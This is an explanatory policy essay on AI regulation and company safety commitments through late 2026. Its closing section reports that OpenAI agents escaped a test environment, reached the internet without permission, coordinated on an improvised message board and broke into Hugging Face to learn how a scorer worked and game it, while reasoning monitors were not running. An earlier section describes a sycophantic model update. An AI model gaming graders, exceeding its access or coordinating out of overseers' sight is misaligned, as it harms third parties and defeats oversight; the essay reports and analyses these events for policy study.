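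The EU weakened its AI Act mainly by postponing part of it. Rules for most high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education and policing, were due to apply in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that legislators approved in June 2026, moved the date to December 2027. The EU's official reason, given in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), was that delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Nobody had found that the systems were safer than previously thought. Raposo (2026), an opponent of the act, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and thinks that the act still overregulates high-risk systems.

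The same regulation banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, a harm that had been in the news all winter, and gave companies only about four months to comply. By contrast, legislators were willing to wait another 16 months for rules on software that might unfairly reject job applicants.

### What applies in the EU in December 2026

The postponement left most of the duties for general-purpose models unchanged. The table uses the law firm Cooley's timetable and the list of banned practices in the European Commission's *AI Act*.

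| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, including social scoring and harmful manipulation | In force since February 2025 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | In force since August 2025; the AI Office can enforce them since August 2026 |
| Telling people when they are dealing with a chatbot; labeling deepfakes | In force since August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | In force since August 2026 for new systems and 2 December 2026 for older ones |
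| Ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Most rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 |
| Most rules for high-risk AI built into products such as toys and medical devices | Postponed to August 2028 |

All providers of general-purpose models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Only providers whose models pose a systemic risk have further duties on evaluation and safety. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

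Enforcement of the EU AI Act has started with requests for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, how these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter urging EU leaders to ensure full enforcement, which could range from evaluating models to fining companies or removing models from the market. The letter points out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Regulators can therefore still concentrate on incidents when enforcing a law designed to address risks in advance.

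### The US orders of June 2026

The Trump administration had opposed state AI laws and promised to remove burdensome regulation. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, then said the White House was considering an order under which models with significant security implications would be released only "after they've been proven safe". Such an order would have resembled the rule Congress adopted for drugs in 1938.

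President Donald Trump's June order was much weaker. It set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to block foreigners' access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Anthropic had to withdraw both until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

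The export-control order was the strictest of the anticipatory measures in the table, and the government did not need a disaster or a new law to impose it. Officials could act quickly because Congress had already given them broad powers over exports for other reasons, just as Kelsey could hold up thalidomide under a law passed because of a poisonous solvent. But outsiders can't easily tell which models the government will restrict, what will prompt a restriction, or how a company can meet the government's requirements. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that the administration was still refusing to release information about the voluntary framework in early November.

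### Chatbots and teenagers

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death.

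The companies changed their products before most legislators had acted. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued it. In November Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Both companies could have made these changes earlier without new technology, so the deaths and lawsuits probably prompted them.

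State Senator Steve Padilla introduced California's SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Garcia's lawsuit, and Garcia campaigned for it. Newsom signed it in October, about twenty months after Setzer's death. The law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, operators must also tell users they know to be minors to take a break and remind them that they are talking to a machine. People injured by a violation can sue. New York passed a similar but narrower requirement in its 2025 budget.

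Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243. It would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He feared that this might amount to a total ban on minors using companion chatbots. Children's deaths, publicly named victims and campaigning by parents helped pass the more moderate SB 243, but were not enough to get the stricter bill signed.

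### Sexual deepfakes

Apps that turn an ordinary photograph of a woman into a fake nude have existed since at least 2019. Cases of US high school students making such images of their classmates helped lead to the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which senators introduced in June 2024 and Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images, real or fake, without consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

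The EU's AI Act of 2024 required people to label deepfakes but did not ban systems that make sexual deepfakes. In late December 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, gained new picture-editing features, and users posted large numbers of sexualized images of women and girls on X. Regulators began investigating X almost immediately under existing EU laws on online platforms and data protection, according to iKNOW Politics.

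The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus, published a month before the Grok scandal, did not ban AI systems that make non-consensual sexual deepfakes. By early February, a growing group of member states wanted a ban because of Grok, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Momentum builds for EU AI Act to ban sexualized deep fakes*. The Council and the Parliament each added one to their positions in March, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* describes the ban as direct fallout from Grok. The official text mentions only "nudification" apps in general. But given the sequence of events, and because six years of less publicized abuse had not led to a ban, this package would probably not have included one without the scandal.

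Britain had drafted and passed its law before the scandal, which affected only when the law would take effect. Parliament made it an offense in 2025 to create sexual deepfakes of adults without consent, but the government had not yet brought the offense into force. In January 2026, during the scandal, the government announced that it would do so.

The EU adopted its ban in response to harm, but complying with it requires foresight. The ban applies to systems built to make sexual deepfakes, and to any system on which they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" if the provider has not taken adequate measures to prevent them. A company releasing an ordinary image generator must therefore consider how people could misuse it. But the ban covers only sexual images, so it is much narrower than the 1938 drug act, which required companies to show that a drug was safe in every respect.

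### The dispute over evidence

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three scholars to lead a study of how California should regulate frontier AI. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) argues that evidence-based policy should draw on historical comparisons, simulations, adversarial testing and scientific reasoning as well as observed harm. It notes that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon could cause extensive damage without seeing one explode.

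The comparison is a little too favorable to their argument. Physicists understood nuclear fission far better than anyone understands large AI models, yet before the first test in 1945, the scientists at Los Alamos placed bets on the size of the explosion, with guesses ranging from nothing to 45,000 tons of TNT. Theory justified extreme caution about the bomb but was much less useful for predicting exactly what it would do. Forecasts about AI are usually even less certain.

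A better argument in the California report is that companies may have evidence of harm and hide it. Tobacco companies suppressed research on the harm from their products, and oil companies publicly misrepresented climate risks that their own internal documents described. If legislators insist on proof of harm, they give companies a reason not to look for it or not to publish what they find. Bommasani and colleagues don't accuse AI companies of doing the same, but they recommend protecting whistleblowers, collecting incident reports and making it easier for outsiders to test models. These measures would be worth having even if the worst fears were wrong, because they would help people find that out.

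The report also quotes an international panel of experts on the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early on weak evidence may lead to useless rules, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared if models improve suddenly. Between the veto and the report, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. A test result like this is evidence of danger that is available before any harm occurs.

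Critics reply that laws written before a harm has occurred will often regulate the wrong thing. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, argued that SB 1047 should have targeted people who misuse models instead of the development of models. Others expected that compliance costs would favor large companies over start-ups, and that fear of liability would discourage developers from publishing their models for anyone to use.

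*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* offers Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 as a warning. The act limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required someone to walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament had in mind steam engines weighing up to fourteen tons, but by the 1890s the same rules applied to cars weighing about one ton. Parliament repealed the flag requirement and raised the speed limit in 1896. Many people have blamed the act for Britain losing its early lead in cars, though the paper does not try to prove this.

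The act is a poor example of regulating hypothetical harm, because members of Parliament mentioned fatal accidents that had already happened. Railway companies and owners of horse-drawn carriages had also lobbied for restrictions on a competitor. The act does show that a rule with fixed technical details can become absurd when the technology changes, whether or not anyone was hurt first. By contrast, the note's other examples include laws that were too weak. Congress passed a steamboat safety law in 1838, after a series of boiler explosions, but too many people still died, and it had to pass two more in 1852 and 1871.

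The AI Act itself is better evidence for the critics. In 2021 the Commission tried to anticipate the dangers of AI with a proposal organized around particular uses. Within two years the most important systems were general-purpose ones. Legislators then added a training-compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, which may become just as outdated. That is presumably why they let the AI Office make exceptions.

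Critics are right to distrust rules that fix technical details in advance, but their objection is weaker against requiring developers to test their models and publish the results. Such a requirement can still work when the technology changes, and it is a relatively small burden if the danger never appears. But it can't stop a developer from publishing bad results and releasing the model anyway. To prevent that, a government needs the power to block a release, and using that power mistakenly does much more harm than requiring an unnecessary test.

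### Liability instead of advance rules

Some critics of advance rules would instead make companies liable for the harm they cause. Legislators would not have to predict which dangers are real or which safeguards will work. Companies would have a reason to work that out themselves, and they know more about their models than any regulator does. They would pay only after harm occurred, but expecting to pay could lead them to add safeguards beforehand. If a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion in damage, its developer can expect to pay $10 million on average, and should be willing to spend up to $5 million on a safeguard that halves the risk.

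The chatbot cases suggest that lawsuits can change what companies do. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's case against Character.AI to go ahead, including claims that treated its app as a defective product. The company restricted minors' conversations that autumn and agreed to settle in January 2026. But the threat of liability already existed before Setzer died, and it had not led Character.AI to restrict those conversations. Companies may underestimate a risk that nobody has sued over, or expect to win if someone does sue.

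Liability works least well for the largest harms. A company worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion in damage can pay at most a tenth of it, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent harm on that scale. If a disaster kills everyone who could sue or destroys the courts, the company pays nothing.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that when a company causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for the larger risk it took. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 100 chance of a $10 million accident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $100 million. To make the company account for all of that, a court would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages whenever the small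 accident happened.

The punitive award would be 1,000 times the actual damage. The US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the harm itself, so legislators would probably have to change the law first. A court hearing the case would also need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, put here at 1 in 10,000. Critics say regulators can't make this kind of forecast, though the court would have a real accident to work from. The proposal gives companies a reason to take warning shots seriously, but it does nothing if the catastrophe comes first.

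Legislators could also combine liability with advance rules. A court could then compare a company's conduct with its published safety framework and use its test records as evidence of what it knew. In Europe, liability plans have also been delayed and cut back. The European Commission proposed AI-specific liability rules in 2022 and abandoned them in 2025. A broader directive treats software as a product, which would make it easier to sue over a defective AI system. Member states must apply its rules from December 9, 2026.

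## What AI companies promised in advance and what they did

California's SB 53 legally requires something that several AI companies had already promised to do. The companies had been publishing safety frameworks since 2023, before any AI system had caused a catastrophe. These frameworks are detailed enough for outsiders to compare the promises with what the companies did later.

### How a safety framework works

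The developer first sets a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which it will need stronger safeguards. A model might reach the threshold if it can help someone with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon. The developer then tests new models for that ability, often by comparing how well people do a harmless version of the task with and without the model's help. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must have safeguards such as filters that block questions about weapons and better protection against theft of the model. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer must delay the release or pause training.

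A bad test result, rather than an accident, therefore triggers the safeguard. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, rather than fire escapes, which limit the losses. It notes that the EU's Code of Practice asks developers to define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached, and to estimate when they will reach it.

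The main weakness is that the same company usually sets the threshold, runs the test and judges the result. It can also rewrite the framework.

### From GPT-2 to Seoul

AI companies took precautions before they had safety frameworks. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. The company released only a small version because it feared people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

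This staged release was anticipatory, since no such model was known to have done serious harm. The concern behind it looks like a false alarm, because the full GPT-2 did little noticeable damage. OpenAI couldn't have withheld the technology for long. In August, two graduate students at Brown University published their own version of the full model, using about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI had not said beforehand what evidence would lead it to release or withhold the model, so outsiders could not check its decision against a plan.

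Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", named after laboratory biosafety levels, which resemble the four levels of safeguards recommended at Asilomar. Anthropic promised to pause training if the safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within the next nine months.

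In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they set. Some missed the deadline, and the commitments included no penalty for missing it.

### Anthropic's stronger safeguards of May 2025

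The first major test of these promises came when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In one of the company's trials, people drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with the model's help as people who had only the internet. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models crossed its threshold for help with such weapons, but said it could not do so for Opus 4. It applied the stronger safeguards without first establishing that the model had crossed the threshold. These included automatic filters on questions and answers about weapons, and more than 100 security controls, some of which limited how fast data could leave the company's systems.

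This is the clearest case of foresight by an AI company. Anthropic named the harm it feared and acted on an inconclusive test result, when nobody was known to have used its models to build such a weapon. It also accepted some drawbacks, since the filters use computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions from biologists. But the safeguards were ready on the day of the release, so Anthropic did not have to choose between keeping its promise and releasing the model.

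Anthropic had also made the promise easier to keep by relaxing its security standard about a week before the release. The standard no longer required it to protect the model's weights against sophisticated theft by employees who already had access to the systems that handled the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, pointed out the change at the time. Anthropic may have had good reasons for it, since insiders are very hard to stop, but relaxing a standard just before having to meet it weakens the case for trusting a company's other standards.

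### The flattering update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with almost anything they said. Users posted examples in which it praised foolish business ideas and encouraged people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with an OpenAI model update. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably rewarded agreeable answers. The update did well in automated tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and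 said it would treat such problems as reasons to block a release.

OpenAI had a warning before the release but acted only afterward, so both the withdrawal and the new rule were reactive. Its framework covered catastrophic dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks but set no threshold for flattery. As a result, OpenAI had prepared more carefully for an attack that nobody had seen than for a fault that its own testers had noticed. Still, trial and error suits this kind of harm, since the company could undo the mistake in days.

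### Loosening the promises

Competition gives companies a reason to make their safety frameworks conditional on what others do. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) points out that Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same capability threshold without them. OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework in April 2025. Mengesha approves of stating such conditions openly but calls this one a relaxation of commitments.

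The argument for such a clause is that if a rival has already released a dangerous model without safeguards, a more careful company may prevent very little harm by holding back. But the clause also lets the least careful company lower everyone else's standards, and a second model without safeguards can add to the danger, for example if it is cheaper or easier to use.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, did not think it would help anyone if Anthropic stopped training while competitors continued. In its new policy, Anthropic replaced many of the firm thresholds with regular public reports on risk, and said it would consider a delay if it was ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

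Chris Painter, the policy director of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had reviewed a draft. He liked the emphasis on public reporting but worried that without firm thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that raised alarm. He took the change as a sign that methods for measuring and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models.

That criticism is persuasive, because the purpose of a threshold is to settle the question before money is at stake. A company that decides case by case will do so just after spending heavily on a model, when a rival is about to release another. Anthropic argues that it could not have kept the old promise without giving the lead to less careful companies. If that is true, the original promise was probably worth less than it appeared in 2023.

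### Moonshot's missing training data

Seventeen Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, also pledged in December 2024 to assess the safety of their models before release, as Zhang and colleagues describe. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a model framework with "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that can lead a developer to restrict a model's release. But Chinese regulation has mostly focused on content and ordinary security rather than catastrophes.

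In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent.

Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, and did so on November 4. Anyone who has the weights can remove a filter that blocks hacking questions, but teaching a model something it never learned takes more work. Changing the training data is therefore one of the few precautions that can still work after the weights are published. It can also make the model less useful to people who defend computer systems, because they need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

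Removing the data was a modest step and only partly anticipatory, since criminals had been using AI in cyberattacks for more than a year. The new model still scored 81 percent, compared with 33 percent for Moonshot's previous model on the same test. The company therefore published a model that was far better at hacking than its predecessor, though somewhat worse than it could have been. A framework with a firm threshold would have required Moonshot to decide whether 81 percent was too high, regardless of the score before the data was removed.

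### Anthropic's decisions of November 2026

One threshold that Anthropic kept applies when AI doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The fear is that models will advance faster than people can make them safe, and eventually build their own successors without people understanding how.

In a securities filing on November 2, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet this threshold. It also admitted that it had failed to notice large accelerations in its own research in time and that this could happen again, according to *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. On November 9, Anthropic said that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. The next day, it said that the company had met the threshold. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models,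 not on what it had observed from current ones, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

Unusually, Anthropic did not wait for firmer evidence, as a company that wanted to avoid trouble could have done. But it may still have been late. METR, which had seen confidential data, found it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by July, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's own indicators, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). When estimates are this uncertain and this close to the threshold, a company can honestly report for months that it is either above or below it.

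On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says that neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if the safety work isn't good enough by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

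Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic paused launches of new frontier models. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on making future models more capable.

Anthropic's stated reason for delaying training was an anticipated risk, but it is harder to say whether it would have delayed without any earlier incidents. OpenAI had paused its own training that summer after a security breach, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's managers also knew about this, and it may have made them more willing to wait. But they were not responding to a failure of the delayed model, because they had not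 started pretraining it.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause, and a third noted that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing its original training schedule.

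### How much time the delay buys

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models how quickly AI could advance, estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The postponement is much shorter than the delay because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can keep improving their methods and using existing models to help, and the delayed model will benefit from what they learn.

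The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic continued it. Lifland expects that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay can be longer than the wait because each new model helps to build the next, so lost time adds up over several generations. Researchers can use the previous model while they wait, which limits the delay.

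Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He compares Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who should stop but only slows down very slightly. If the aim is to give the world more time, he is right that these measures hardly matter.

But the training delay was not mainly meant to postpone capabilities. If Anthropic uses six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two days. The forecasts also come from a simulation of events that nobody has seen, and they depend heavily on assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, so they are more useful for comparing the two measures than for predicting a date.

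In February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and in November it delayed training even though no promise required it to. Its written policy was therefore a poor guide to its behavior both times. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had seen this problem in the companies' earlier slowdowns and told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down."

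### When waiting pays

Whether a company delays a risky model depends partly on how much of the possible harm it would have to pay for. Let p be the chance that releasing the model now causes a disaster that a delay would prevent, L the size of the loss, and s the share of the loss that the company would bear through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. A company that cares only about money will delay if

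p × L × s > C

where C is what the delay costs it.

Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of causing $100 billion in damage, and a short delay would give the company time to fix the fault. The expected damage is $2 billion. The delay would cost the company $500 million in profit and its customers $300 million, because they would have to wait for a better product. Society would be $1.2 billion better off if the company waited.

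But if the company would bear only 10 percent of the damage, waiting saves it an expected $200 million and costs it $500 million, so it releases the model. Its managers may agree with every figure in the calculation, and they don't have to be ignorant or reckless to make this choice. They would wait only if the company bore more than a quarter of the loss, since $500 million is a quarter of $2 billion.

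The formula helps explain why OpenAI withdrew the flattering update so quickly. Before the release, p was a guess based on a few testers' unease. Afterwards, the company could see the fault, its customers were complaining, and it could restore the old version cheaply. For a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, s is likely to be much smaller. Amodei wants to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness but does not think liability is enough without regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees because the incentives "do not line up."

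Mengesha makes the same point about safety spending in general. The company that slows down bears the whole burden, while everyone benefits, including its competitors. He also cites experiments in which groups had to pay together to avoid a disaster. When people didn't know exactly where the danger point was, they stopped contributing, even if they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. AI companies are in a similar position, since nobody knows what level of capability is dangerous.

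### Competition

Much of the cost of a delay comes from losing customers to rivals. Suppose this accounts for $400 million of the $500 million in the example. If every company delayed for the same period, customers would have no better product to switch to, and each company would lose only the other $100 million.

| | One company waits | All companies wait |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss the company avoids | $200 million | $200 million |
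| Cost of waiting to the company | $500 million | $100 million |
| Does waiting pay? | No | Yes |

AI companies deciding whether to wait face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by going ahead whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer that everyone waited. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote in a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing down together.

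Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company would lose to its rivals if it did not automate its own research, and that it would slow down only if the whole industry did. About a month later, Anthropic briefly delayed its training without the rest of the industry. A formula that counts only lawsuits and lost customers would not have predicted this delay.

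One explanation is that caution can also benefit a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company attracts better staff by behaving responsibly and its rivals then copy it to compete. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practice persuaded them to join, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This lowers C and could make a small delay profitable. However, this is Amodei's own account of his company, and the incentive works best for precautions that are visible and fairly cheap.

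Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day the delay was announced, ABC News reports. This is weak evidence against the idea that shareholders will not tolerate any caution, because it covers one day's trading in a company that had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, and the shares may have risen for other reasons. Stuart Russell's prediction that investors would fire a chief executive was about a much longer halt.

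### The antitrust suit

In the United States, it might be illegal for AI companies to agree to delay products together, even if each would lose much less that way than by waiting alone. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products looks a lot like one. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

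The subscribers will have to show an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that it isn't enough for competitors to behave the same way, since each may have decided independently. Public statements by several executives that the industry should slow down are therefore weak evidence, particularly if their companies keep releasing models as fast as they can.

A real agreement would be much harder to defend, even if the companies made it for good reasons. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was unsafe and said such arguments should be made to Congress. AI companies that agreed to delay their models would have to explain why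 their case was different, and could owe three times the damages if they lost.

The suit could discourage cooperation even if it fails, because company lawyers may advise executives not to discuss timing with each other. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their opposition is reasonable, since companies could use a broad exemption to keep prices high or newcomers out in the name of safety.

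A law that required every developer to wait would avoid most of this difficulty, because companies can obey the same rule without making an agreement with each other. Amodei now proposes that Congress require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors, and let the government block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. But American law would not bind Chinese developers. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China.

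## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026: warnings, incident and response

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. The damage was modest. The models took passwords, some internal data and four private collections of code. But OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking anyone without authorization. Agents are AI systems that use tools such as a web browser to work through long tasks by themselves. OpenAI's technical report gives dates for the warning signs its staff had seen over the previous two months, so outsiders can check whether people acted on the warnings or only after the harm.

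The agents were working on a set of hacking problems, some of which may have had no solution. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behavior, and the two groups found that about 700 took part in the attack. The agents already had a way to produce the answers. They broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

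### Two months of signals

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know what this meant |
| June 27 | A security alert led staff to a hacking evaluation | Let the evaluation continue |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Opened an incident and took the service offline |
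| July 7 | Repairs were in place | Resumed the hacking evaluations |
| July 8–13 | Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice the breach |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an unknown attacker | Asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data |
| July 19–20 | Another alert went off | Stopped the tests and found that its own agents were probably responsible |
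| July 21 | | Told the public |

The activity in May was already an incident, since the agents had broken through a limit that OpenAI had set for them. Some agents also used other people's exposed login details for Hugging Face that month, though OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July breach. OpenAI therefore had actual experience of this kind of failure, rather than only a theory about future AI, before anyone outside the company complained.

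### Why the signals did not lead to action

The team that noticed the messages in May was not in charge of the response in July, and the leaders who were in charge did not realize that agents were cooperating. Each event also had a less worrying explanation. The June alert came during a test of whether models could hack, so signs of hacking probably looked like the test working as intended. The July 5 incident looked like a break-in through faulty software, and the security team responded by repairing the software.

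The repair happened to erase the agents' messages, which made the problem look closer to solved than it was. Agents rebuilt the message board within a day of the tests resuming. The NASA experiments found that people often feel safer after a near miss, and a successful repair may have the same effect.

OpenAI had monitors that checked models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these evaluations. The company had focused on training runs and the agents its own staff used, which it considered riskier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This test favors the monitors, because OpenAI had used lessons from the breach to improve its detection of this kind of behavior.

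It is harder to say whether letting the June test continue was a bad decision at the time. If 99 of every 100 such alerts are harmless, staff who ignore them all will be right 99 times and will look careless only after the harmful one. OpenAI, however, says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", and it has since written clearer rules on who must respond to an alert, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

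According to a *New York Times* article excerpted in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, two employees also emailed executives a more general warning months before the breach, saying that OpenAI was not doing enough about security, and the executives ignored them. Somebody at any large company is probably unhappy about security, and people remember the complaints that came true, but these two employees were right and had written to people with the power to act.

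Most of what outsiders know about the missed signals comes from OpenAI. The company asked METR and Redwood to look only at July 7 to 13, after the decisions made in May, in June and on July 5.

### What OpenAI changed

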